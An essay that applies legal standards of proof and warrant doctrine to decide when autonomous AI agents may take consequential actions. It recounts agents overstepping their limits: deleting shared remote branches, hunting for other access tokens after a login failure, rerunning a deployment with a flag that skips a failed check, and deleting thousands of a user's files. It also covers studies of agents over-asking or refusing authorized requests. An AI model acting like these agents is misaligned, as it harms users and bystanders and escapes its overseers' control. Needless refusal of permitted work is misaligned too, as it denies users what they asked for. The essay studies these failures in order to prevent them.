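# What Justification an Autonomous Agent Should Need Before Acting

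## What the question asks, and the legal terms it borrows

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person choosing each step. People use agents to write software, sort email, book travel and buy groceries, and an agent will often delete a file or send a message before anyone has reviewed the action. The engineers who set which commands an agent may run without asking permission have to decide what must be true before it acts. Courts have worked for centuries on the similar problem of when an officer may search a house or arrest someone, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

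### A deletion from Anthropic's incident log

The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of occasions on which its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several. In one of them a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel copy of a code base, where a programmer can work without disturbing the main version. Local branches sit on the programmer's own machine; remote branches sit on a server that a whole team may share. The agent listed the remote branches, put together a pattern to match the names of the ones to remove, and issued a delete command. Anthropic thinks something should have stopped it, since the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. (The company has since built a reviewer model, a second AI model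 that checks commands before they run, to block deletions like this one.)

There are three separate things to ask about this case.

Was the agent sure enough? It chose its target branches by name, and a name is weak evidence that nobody needs a branch any more. A branch called "old-login" could hold a colleague's unfinished fix.

One question is whether the request covered deleting the branches. "Clean up" can mean deleting the stale ones, or listing them and asking before deleting any. Even an agent that was certain every branch was stale would not have known whether this user wanted the remote ones deleted, or had the authority to request that.

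Did anyone else check? In Anthropic's telling, nobody looks at the list between the pattern match and the delete.

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the other two, as more examples from the same log show. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name. The instruction to cancel was clear, but the agent was guessing which job the user meant. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens. Those tokens might well have worked, but whoever issued them may have meant them for a different task. A third agent ran a deployment command that failed an automatic pre-check, then ran it again with a flag that skips the check.

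### Agents, principals and consequential actions

The word "agent" was used in law long before it was used in software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, quote the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, under which one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. The principal of an AI agent is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition of "agent" keeps the idea of pursuing someone else's objectives but drops any requirement that the agent be a legal person or have legal authority to act. Calling a program an agent therefore doesn't establish that it is authorized to do what it is able to do.

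The gap mattered less when AI models only produced text, because a reader could ignore a bad paragraph. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as a turning point. Operator is an agent that types, clicks and scrolls through websites to order groceries or book flights. If an agent places a bad order, somebody has to cancel it, and the shop may no longer allow that.

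Most of what an agent does needs no special justification, and requiring it for every file opened would make agents useless. The concern is with consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to undo, are costly, or affect people who did not ask for them. Other papers make similar distinctions. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability, counts an action as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves material sums or has legal consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts actions by type instead: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

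Types of operation are easier for a user to recognize and for software to detect, but they are a rough guide to how much is at stake. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Deleting the trash was the task, but using the same command on the backup was a disaster, and three of the four agents did it.

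An action can also be consequential and proper. In the permission-policy study, participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them, and both groups included spending, sending and deleting. It is therefore reasonable to ask for the justification of a consequential action, but not to forbid it just because it is consequential.

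### Permission and good grounds

Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, covering a stated action or range of actions. A user who says "cancel my job" is entitled to cancel their own job but probably not a colleague's. Even a broad permission has limits. *Acting with AI* argues that a user who tells a communications agent to send replies autonomously has not licensed it to invent defamatory claims about a third party and send them.

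An agent may be able to do something it isn't permitted to do. Zhang and colleagues built their test around this difference. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks and ran them in a simulated environment where the forbidden action was technically possible, so only the agent's reading of its instructions could prevent it. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate was nearly the same among completed runs, at 19.1 percent, so finishing the task was no sign that an agent had stayed within bounds. Agents seem to fail at inferring limits that nobody wrote down. When Qu and colleagues removed only the passage spelling out what the user had consented to from their prompts, Claude Code's rate of overstepping on the paired scenarios rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

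Justification means the grounds an agent has, before it acts, for believing both that the action is authorized and that it will do what is intended. It is therefore broader than authorization, and an agent can have grounds for one of these beliefs but not the other.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) report a developer's story from September 2026 in which an agent had permission to act but lacked good grounds. The developer had told Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies, test them, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went smoothly. The last required rebuilding the test copy, which meant deleting about 7,300 files from the old one. But 614 of the folders in the copy were pointers to the developer's real files. The agent did not recognize them as pointers, followed them, and deleted another 48,218 files.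 It had permission to clear the copy but no adequate grounds for believing that its command would clear only the copy, so a mistake about a fact led it to violate the developer's explicit instruction to leave the originals alone.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate good grounds without permission with a fictional user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. When the agent gives its suggestions, it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. It judged them correctly, since the archived threads were low priority and the deleted emails were promotions. But Emily had asked only for suggestions, and the agent made a decision she had kept for herself.

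Since nothing bad happened, the complaint seems a little fussy for threads that Emily can restore in a click. It seems stronger for the deletions, because she learned they were harmless only by checking, and an agent that reads a request for advice as an order will also do so when its judgment is wrong. The agents in the experiment overstepped in harmful cases too. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs where the action did direct harm and 20.8 percent where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

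Users complain about similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, counts 498 reports (7.5 percent) of agents going beyond the scope of the task and 276 (4.2 percent) of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. It counts 81 reports of agents asking when they should have proceeded. People are probably quicker to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, so the last figure may understate how annoying the questions are.

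Agents that consult their principal seem to overstep less often. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that did so before finishing overstepped 14.0 percent of the time, against 21.6 percent for the rest. This is a correlation, and the simulated principal was unusually good because it was scripted to refuse every out-of-bounds proposal an agent put to it.

The grounds must also exist before the agent acts. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described what happened when he asked Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, which he later recovered from Dropbox. Claude then wrote to him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". That explanation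 may be accurate, but it came too late to help anyone decide whether the deletion should go ahead.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) turns this distinction into a design. Before the system grants an agent the power to change anything, there must be a fixed record of the proposed change, the circumstances it relies on, the policy that allows it, its risk assessment, and the limit of what the agent may execute. The paper contrasts this record with audit messages, which typically come after the fact, and with explanations in ordinary language, which can persuade even when no one can verify them. Requiring the explanation in advance would not make it verifiable, and an agent can produce a poor reason before acting as easily as afterwards. Anthropic gives "this target is definitely agent-owned" as an example of a rationalization that might talk a reviewer into a bad decision. For the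 old branches, real grounds would be facts that someone other than the agent could look up, such as the date of the last change or a message from the branch's owner saying that it can be deleted.

### What the law of warrants offers

Law is useful here because it has long dealt with agents who hold power over others and have to act before a full hearing. An officer who wants to search a house for stolen goods cannot wait for a trial to establish that the goods are there, because the search produces evidence for the trial. The householder might have a good answer but is usually absent when someone decides whether to allow the search. So judges and legislators had to work out how much evidence is enough to justify a search before trial, how precisely to describe what the officer may do, and whose judgment should count besides the officer's.

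These solutions also work without knowledge of the actor's reasoning. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) observes that human institutions have controlled consequential actions by requiring independently attested evidence at the point of action, mostly without examining the actor's reasoning. That suits AI agents, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The paper regards most of the necessary mechanisms as already available, but leaves open which actions should require such evidence and what the evidence should be.

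Desai (2026) uses the law of agency to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, but looks to computer science for solutions rather than imposing rules made for humans on software. Desai argues that ordinary software architecture already handles several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. This argument has force, because a server that refuses a delete command does not need to deter anyone from sending it. But someone has to decide which deletions the server should refuse. In the branch case, the user's account evidently had the power to delete remote branches, so the command went through. Legal concepts are most useful for deciding what the server should permit.

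The best-known statement of what an officer needs is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. It was largely a reaction to general warrants, as Justia's *Scope of the Amendment* recounts. Those warrants let their holders decide whom to arrest, where to search or what to take. The amendment, as printed in FindLaw's *The Need for a Warrant to Conduct a Search or Seizure*, secures people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant may issue only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and it must "particularly" describe the location of the search and the people or items that officers will take.

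A valid warrant therefore has four parts:

- Probable cause is the evidence that US law requires for a search warrant or an arrest. It sits well below what a conviction needs, on a ladder of standards of proof.
- The oath or affirmation commits the officers, who swear that the evidence is true to the best of their knowledge.
- Particularity is the requirement that the warrant describe specifically where officers may search and what or whom they may seize.
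- A neutral magistrate, a judicial officer independent of the police, decides whether to issue it. This part is not in the text. The casebook chapter *Fourth Amendment* traces it to the Supreme Court, citing *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971).

Three of the four match the questions about the deleted branches. Probable cause concerns how sure the agent was, particularity concerns whether the request covered the action, and the magistrate corresponds to having someone else check. The U.S. Supreme Court listed only these three as requirements for a warrant in *Dalia v. United States* (1979). The oath is harder to match, because an officer who lies under oath risks prosecution and an AI agent that misreports what it found risks nothing comparable. If anyone is to answer for the facts, it will have to be a person or a company.

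The main difference is whom the rules protect, and from whom. The Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures by the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) sets out, so the warrant requirement protects citizens from officers they did not hire and cannot dismiss. An AI agent usually serves the person who instructs it. Emily can authorize her agent to delete anything in her inbox on little or no evidence, and she bears the loss if it guesses wrong. If the agent demanded as much proof from her as a warrant requires, it would be protecting her from herself, and she would soon stop using it.

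The agent's actions may also affect other people, however. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classed 261 of 695 incidents as boundary violations, in which the agent went further than the user understood they had delegated. Some of these incidents affected people the request had never covered. The owner of a job on a shared cluster gave the agent no instructions and cannot call it off. That person's position is much closer to the householder's, and the principal's approval is weaker justification than it seems, because the principal is the one who wants the action taken. In the branch request, if the agent had deleted only local branches, the user would have borne the loss alone, but the remote branches may have belonged to anyone on the team.

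## How sure an agent should be before it acts

An agent that deletes a shared branch can rarely be certain that nobody needs it. Police officers and juries can rarely be certain either, so US law lets them act on a claim without certainty if the evidence is strong enough. The required strength is called a standard of proof, and it rises in steps as the consequences of a mistake get worse.

### From a pat-down to a prison sentence

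Reasonable suspicion, the weakest of the five main standards, lets an officer stop someone briefly and pat down their outer clothing for weapons. It comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past the same store window and looking in, about a dozen times altogether. He thought they were planning a robbery and might be armed, so he stopped them and a third man they had been talking to, patted all three down and found two revolvers. The trial court did not believe he had enough evidence for an arrest, but the Supreme Court upheld the search. It said the only way to judge a search was to weigh the need for it against the intrusion. McFadden could point to specific things he had seen, and he kept the search small, reaching under outer clothing only after he felt a gun.

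Probable cause, the standard for search warrants and arrests, is the next step up. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Susan Gates of dealing drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court said the letter alone was not enough, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. But federal agents then watched Lance Gates fly to Florida and start driving north the next morning, as the writer had predicted, and the Court found the letter and these observations together sufficient. The test is whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence in a particular place. Judges weigh all the facts together, so strength in one part of the evidence can make up for weakness in another.

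The other three standards are used in trials. In most lawsuits over money, courts require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than not. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained why in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes wrongly favor one side or the other. When one private party sues another for damages, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying the plaintiff compensation, so there is no reason to guard against one mistake more than the other.

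A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt because, as Justice Harlan saw it, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. He was writing about a case in which a New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a pocketbook, while conceding that the proof might leave room for reasonable doubt. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, and the boy faced up to six years in custody. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the judge had applied the lower standard.

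Clear and convincing evidence lies between a preponderance and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required it when a state wanted to commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court thought a preponderance too weak because the man stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. It declined to require the criminal standard partly because doctors, relatives and friends would keep seeing the patient and could get a wrongful commitment corrected. The Court also thought psychiatric diagnosis so uncertain that the state might never meet the criminal standard, even for patients who badly needed care.

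For agents too, a standard that no one can meet is effectively a ban. An engineer who tells an agent to be 99.9 percent sure that a branch is unused before deleting it may have unintentionally banned it from deleting branches.

### Who loses when the evidence is missing

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof. It determines who must supply the evidence, and so who loses if there isn't any. In *Davis v. United States* (1895), a murder case that the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *Winship*, the trial judge had told jurors to convict if the evidence about the defendant's sanity was evenly balanced. The Court threw out the conviction because the judge had in effect made the defendant prove that he was insane, when the prosecution should have had to prove that he was sane.

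Agents often have evenly balanced evidence, or none. Suppose an agent cannot find out when anyone last used a branch because the server's log goes back only a month. If the rule is to delete a branch unless its owner shows that it is in use, the burden is on the owner, who may not know that anyone is asking. If the agent must instead keep a branch unless it can show that the branch is abandoned, the burden is on the agent and the branch stays. These rules would give opposite results here even if they demanded equally strong evidence.

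Before a consequential action, the agent should usually have to show that the action is justified, because it is proposing the change and can look things up. The people affected may not be able to object. For example, the owner of a branch on a shared server may be on holiday.

### What judges said when asked for percentages

None of these opinions fixes a percentage for its standard. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, describes asking every federal judge for percentages in 1981. Between 164 and 175 judges answered for each of the five standards, with these averages:

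| Standard of proof | An example of what it permits | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop and a pat-down for weapons | 30% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Judgment in a lawsuit over money | 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment to a mental hospital | 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

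The averages rise in the expected order, but the judges disagreed widely. Their answers for probable cause ranged from 10 to 90 percent. More than half put it at 50 percent or higher, although the average was lower (44.52 percent as printed, 45.8 when calculated from the individual answers). Twenty-one judges said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 100 percent, which would mean acquitting everyone, as Judge Jack Weinstein had already pointed out. When Weinstein polled ten judges of his own court, the figures for that standard ranged from 76 to 95 percent, and one judge declined to give any. McCauliff's judges even gave different figures for a preponderance (55 percent) and its definition, "more probable than not" (53 percent).

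Many of the judges disliked the exercise. Some told McCauliff that percentages were mechanical, and others said that judges do not think in such terms. In *Gates*, the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that a precise number for probable cause would help anyone. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet invented a way to measure how strongly a person believes something.

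A court that does rely on numbers can end up arguing about them. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, an article in a journal for judges, gives an example.

*Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) describes a juvenile's robbery trial in which the only evidence was eyewitness testimony, given with a certainty of "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the finding of guilt by two votes to one, relying partly on an older survey of judges. A third of those judges had said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires 100 percent certainty, a third had said 90 or 95 percent, and a third had said 80 percent. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports that the dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

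In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe argued that even if mathematical methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with the other purposes of trials. For example, a judge who tells jurors to convict if they are 95 percent sure of guilt has told them how much risk of convicting an innocent person is acceptable.

This objection seems much weaker for branch deletions, because the wording of the rule doesn't affect anyone's reputation and the rule has to be in a form that software can apply. Wigmore's problem is harder to avoid, because an agent's stated confidence may not match how often it is right, and some philosophers and lawyers doubt that probability is the right thing to measure.

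### Working out the threshold from the costs of a mistake

Harlan wanted the choice of a standard to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. He cited John Kaplan's 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, which turns the idea into a formula. Under this formula, as given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, one should convict when the probability of guilt multiplied by the badness of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the badness of convicting an innocent one.

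The same reasoning works for an agent. Let p be the probability that an action is right, meaning that the principal has authorized it and it will do what the principal intends. A right action gains B, a wrong one costs H, and doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is then worth

pB − (1 − p)H

and this is greater than zero when

p > H / (H + B).

If H and B are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to the judges' average of 90 percent. But Blackstone may have been comparing numbers of people rather than how bad each error is. The number of guilty people who go free for each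 innocent person convicted depends on the threshold, who comes to trial, and how good the evidence is.

For the remote branches, let the benefit of deleting one stale branch be B = 1. The harm of losing a colleague's unfinished fix might be 50 times as large, so H = 50. The threshold is then 50/51, or 0.980. An agent that is 95 percent sure should leave the branch alone, even though the average judge in McCauliff's survey would convict someone of a crime with less certainty than that. Deleting a branch requires more certainty because it gains so little that even a small chance of losing real work outweighs the benefit, whereas letting a guilty person go free is a serious harm.

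Making mistakes easier to undo lowers the threshold. If the server kept deleted branches for a month, the loss from a mistaken deletion might be only 2, and the threshold would fall to 2/3. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about psychiatric commitments that doctors could correct.

### Adding the option to ask

So far the agent can only act or do nothing, but it can usually ask as well. Suppose it can put the deletion to a reviewer who is always right, at a cost c for the delay and the interruption. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the formula.) The reviewer approves the deletion if it is right and refuses it if it is wrong, so asking is worth pB − c on average. Acting without asking is worth more than that only when (1 − p)H is less than c, or in other words when

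p > 1 − c/H.

Asking beats doing nothing when pB is greater than c, so when p exceeds c/B.

If a question costs a tenth of what a deletion gains, c = 0.1. The threshold for deleting without asking rises from 0.980 to 0.998, and asking beats doing nothing once p exceeds 0.1. Here is the average value of each choice at a few levels of confidence:

| Probability that the deletion is right | Delete without asking | Ask first | Do nothing |
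|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −47.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −24.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −4.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

At 99 percent confidence, deleting the branch is better than leaving it, so an agent with nobody to ask should delete it. But asking is worth nearly twice as much as deleting. Asking is the best option at most levels of confidence between "almost certainly wrong" and "almost certainly right".

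The threshold for acting without asking no longer depends on the benefit B. A perfect reviewer approves every good deletion, so the agent gets the benefit either way and only has to compare the expected harm with the burden of asking. B matters again once that burden exceeds about 0.98, nearly the value of the deletion, because asking is then never the best choice and the threshold returns to 0.980.

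An agent can also reduce the burden of asking by grouping its questions. If it has 20 branches to delete, it can show the user one list. If checking the list still counts as a loss of 0.1 in total, each branch's share is 0.005, and the threshold for skipping the question rises to 0.9999. That total may be too low, because checking 20 names probably takes longer than checking one. The calculation also assumes that the deletions can wait, so urgent actions need separate treatment.

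### Proportionality and its critics

The law professor Christopher Slobogin has argued that the balancing in *Terry* should become a general rule for searches. Under his proportionality principle, the police would need stronger grounds for more intrusive searches. A brief look into a car would need little justification, and the most intrusive searches might need more than probable cause. He has ranked police methods using surveys that ask people how intrusive they find each one.

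The main objections predate the principle. The *Terry* opinion recounts an argument against allowing smaller searches on weaker grounds, which held that the Fourth Amendment requires specific justification for any intrusion and that courts that accept less will encourage more intrusions. Another objection is that a sliding scale is hard to use. In *Dunaway v. New York* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to extend the *Terry* balancing to a man whom police had taken in for questioning without probable cause, partly because officers need a single, familiar standard. McCauliff similarly concluded that giving judges more phrases with finer percentages would not make their decisions better or easier.

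A handful of classes is probably better than a continuous scale, because the people who write and audit the rules can't keep track of a thousand thresholds, even if software can apply them. The worry about encouraging small intrusions seems more serious for agents, because somebody has to judge what counts as small. If the agent makes that judgment itself and underrates an action that sounds minor, such as "clean up old branches", it will also require too little evidence before acting.

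### Thresholds written for AI agents

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that an AI system's action would violate a safety requirement, and blocking the action if the estimate was too high. Several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence but disagree about the danger, so they used the estimate from a cautious theory that was still plausible. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this gives an upper bound on the true risk, but left open how to compute this bound for practical systems. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals and could screen an agent's actions in this way. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop it.

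A cap on the chance of harm is another way to state the asking rule. For the branch, the agent may act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below c/H, or 0.2 percent. But a single cap for every action would be too strict for a formatting change and too loose for a large payment.

In *Toward a Science of Intent* (April 2026), Armesto and Kolb vary the confidence threshold with the severity of the action. They give each action a severity score, and the agent may act alone only if it is confident enough that four conditions all hold: it has understood the request, is relying on acceptable evidence, is using a permitted method, and has the authority to act. The required confidence never falls as severity rises. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may place a hold on a domestic fare in the same cabin without approval if the price increase stays under a cap, but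 it must get approval before changing an international trip.

The test is harder to pass than it looks because all four conditions must hold together. An agent that is 99 percent sure of each condition could be as little as 96 percent sure of all four, which is below the 98 percent needed for the branch deletion even when there is nobody to ask. Armesto and Kolb also warn that steps can be acceptable individually but not in sequence. For example, a company may let one person draft or approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

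Their paper is a conceptual proposal without an experiment, and it does not specify how quickly the threshold should rise. The formula 1 − c/H would be one way to set that rate. It also shows that when a reliable reviewer is available, what the action would gain does not affect whether to ask. This answers the possible complaint that a threshold based on severity alone ignores the gain, although the gain does matter when there is nobody to ask.

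*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, June 2026) begins with how developers test agents. Many benchmarks score only whether the agent finishes the task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to check may run out of steps and get none. Stopping scores the same zero as a wrong guess, even if the guess would have leaked someone's credit card. These tests set H to zero in the formula, so the threshold is also zero and an agent should always guess.

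Under a proposal called informed abstention, an agent pauses before a step when something specific is missing. It names what is missing, then asks for it, runs a limited check or hands the decision to a person. For example, the agent would pause if a user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs, if it cannot confirm that a server has restarted, or if a payment needs explicit approval that nobody has given. The pause depends on what the operation requires, not on the agent's general level of confidence.

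This avoids the problem of measuring belief, and in simple cases it agrees with the formula. With two Sarahs and no other clue, p is one half, so guessing is better than asking only if paying the wrong person is less than twice as bad as asking.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on 144 simulated requests in human resources and server administration. In 120 of them something was missing, and in 24 the user had properly authorized the action. When the prompt told them to proceed efficiently and not delay, the seven models tested stopped on 51 to 80 percent of the hazardous requests. A more cautious prompt helped, but some models then completed almost none of the authorized requests. GPT-4o went from stopping on 53 percent of hazardous requests to 83 percent, but the number of authorized requests it completed fell from 19 of the 24 to one. Enforcing the rule in software that checked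 each tool call before it ran worked better, stopping 88 to 91 percent of hazardous requests across the seven models and letting 75 to 92 percent of authorized ones through.

The comparison slightly favors the software check, because the runs with the check also included an instruction not to ask again if the user had already said yes. The prompt-only runs lacked that instruction, which may explain some of the improvement. There were also only 24 authorized requests, so each one moves the result by about four percentage points. Still, the GPT-4o result is a useful warning that instructing a model to be careful leaves it with a threshold nobody chose.

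### When nobody knows the harm in advance

The estimates of harm in the branch example are invented, and an obvious objection is that real estimates would be too. Nobody can say in advance whether losing a colleague's fix would do 50 times as much harm as the deletion does good, or 500 times.

The agent often does not need to know H, the harm of a mistake, exactly. Under the asking rule, it should act alone only if H is less than c/(1 − p). If the agent is 90 percent sure and c is still 0.1, H would have to be below 1, which is less than the benefit of deleting the branch. Almost any estimate of H is higher than that, so whether H is 50 or 500, the agent should ask first. At 99 percent the cutoff is 10, and the agent should still ask in both cases. At 99.9 percent the cutoff is 100, so the agent should act alone if H is 50 but ask if it is 500. The objection is therefore strongest when the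 agent is nearly certain.

It gets stronger if rare mistakes are much worse than ordinary ones. Suppose that 99 out of 100 mistaken deletions each do 10 units of harm, and the hundredth destroys the only copy of a product release and does 4,010. The formula should use the average, which is 50. But a team that has seen a dozen mistakes has probably never seen the worst kind, and would guess 10. An agent relying on that guess would delete without asking when it is 99.5 percent sure, even though it should ask.

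People are also more likely to underestimate the harm from acting wrongly than the burden of asking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that users notice an unnecessary question immediately, while the damage from an unauthorized action may appear later, fall on several people and get blamed on something else. A company that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will count nearly all of c and only part of H. They also suggest recording unauthorized actions as failures even before any harm appears, which would at least show how often the agent takes the risk.

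Sometimes the harm depends on the same fact that the agent has got wrong, so a low estimate of H needs evidence too. Clearing a disposable test copy does almost no harm if it goes badly, and anyone would have said the same about clearing the developer's test folder before the agent followed the folder's pointers and deleted 48,218 real files.

Courts avoid much of this by applying one standard to all criminal trials, so a judge does not have to estimate how bad it would be to convict a particular defendant. The people who deploy agents can similarly sort actions into classes, such as remote deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and choose a threshold for each. They should set H higher where the loss would fall on someone who gave the agent no instructions. Surveys like Slobogin's could help rank the classes, since the people affected may see the harm differently from the engineers.

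Any such classes will be too strict for some actions. A remote branch that the agent itself created five minutes ago needs less protection than one with a colleague's work on it, but a rule for all remote deletions treats them alike. The company can write an exception for branches that the server's records show the agent created. It should not leave the exception to the agent's judgment, because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note, a model can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can talk it into treating a risky action as routine.

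## Why a high probability may not be enough

The threshold formula depends on the probability that an action is right, but not on where that probability comes from. It gives two equally sure agents the same answer, even if one has read a message from the branch's owner and the other knows only that most old branches are useless. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this difference in evidence should matter, mostly using two examples.

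### The rodeo and the bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. If the organizers sue that spectator for the price of admission, the probability that the spectator did not pay is 0.501. A civil court requires only a preponderance of the evidence, so the spectator should apparently lose. Cohen thought this plainly unjust. The organizers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although they admit that 499 people had already paid.

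Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, replies that no court would face this case. A plaintiff has to accuse the defendant of a particular wrongful act, and the 501 people who didn't pay each committed a separate one. The chance that this spectator committed any given one of those acts is only 1 in 1,000. But Schauer accepts that his answer doesn't work for the other example, where everyone knows which accident the lawsuit is about.

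That example comes from a real case, which Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver named Betty Smith into a parked car and did not stop. She hadn't seen the bus clearly, and there were no other witnesses. Rapid Transit ran the only bus line on that street, so the bus was probably its own, though it could have been chartered. She sued the company and lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision.

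*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the case. In one, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns about 70 percent of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says the bus was a Blue Bus. A court will accept the witness's testimony but typically not the market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same. Most people agree with the courts, a reaction that psychologists have confirmed in experiments (Ross, *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*).

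### What the numbers might lack

One explanation is that good evidence has a causal connection to what happened. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses a similar accident in a town where six out of ten cabs are red. A witness's report that the cab looked red would count as good evidence, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party that Red Cab threw for its drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain why one of them was swerving. But Red Cab's share of the town's cabs neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. A jury that relied on the share alone would be right only by luck, and Thomson sympathizes with the view that this makes the verdict unjust.

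But courts also rely on evidence without this kind of causal connection. Suppose a witness has a grudge against Blue Bus and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony has no causal link to the color of the bus, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably believe her.

Enoch and colleagues look instead at whether the evidence would probably have been different if the claim had been false, a property they call sensitivity. They compare the bus case to a lottery. If you hold one ticket in a million, you don't know from the odds alone that it has lost. You do know if you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint leaves you no surer than the odds did. Had your ticket won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Similarly, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would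 probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of the buses.

They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They argue that if you had to choose a legal system for your children to live under, you should choose the one that convicts fewer innocent people, regardless of whether its evidence meets philosophers' standards. They defend the courts' practice by its effect on incentives. A spectator at the rodeo who will have to pay the organizers afterwards in any case has little reason to pay at the gate.

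The witness with a grudge is a problem for this account too, because she would have blamed Blue Bus even if the bus had been someone else's. Smith adds a case in which 100 people carry televisions out of a store during a riot, and only one of them has paid. If Joe, one of the 100, stole his on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without one, nobody would have seen him carrying a television had he not stolen it. The statistical evidence is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but convicting him on it still seems wrong. Worse, the court can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first knowing whether Joe is guilty. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against counterexamples but remain skeptical that theories of knowledge should settle legal policy.

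Smith proposes that the evidence should be such that a mistake would need an explanation. If the witness was wrong about the bus, she must have lied or hallucinated, or another company's bus must have carried the Blue Bus logo. A mistake based on market share needs no such explanation, because some of the buses belonged to other companies. Smith calls the stronger kind of evidence normic support, and suggests requiring it alongside a high probability.

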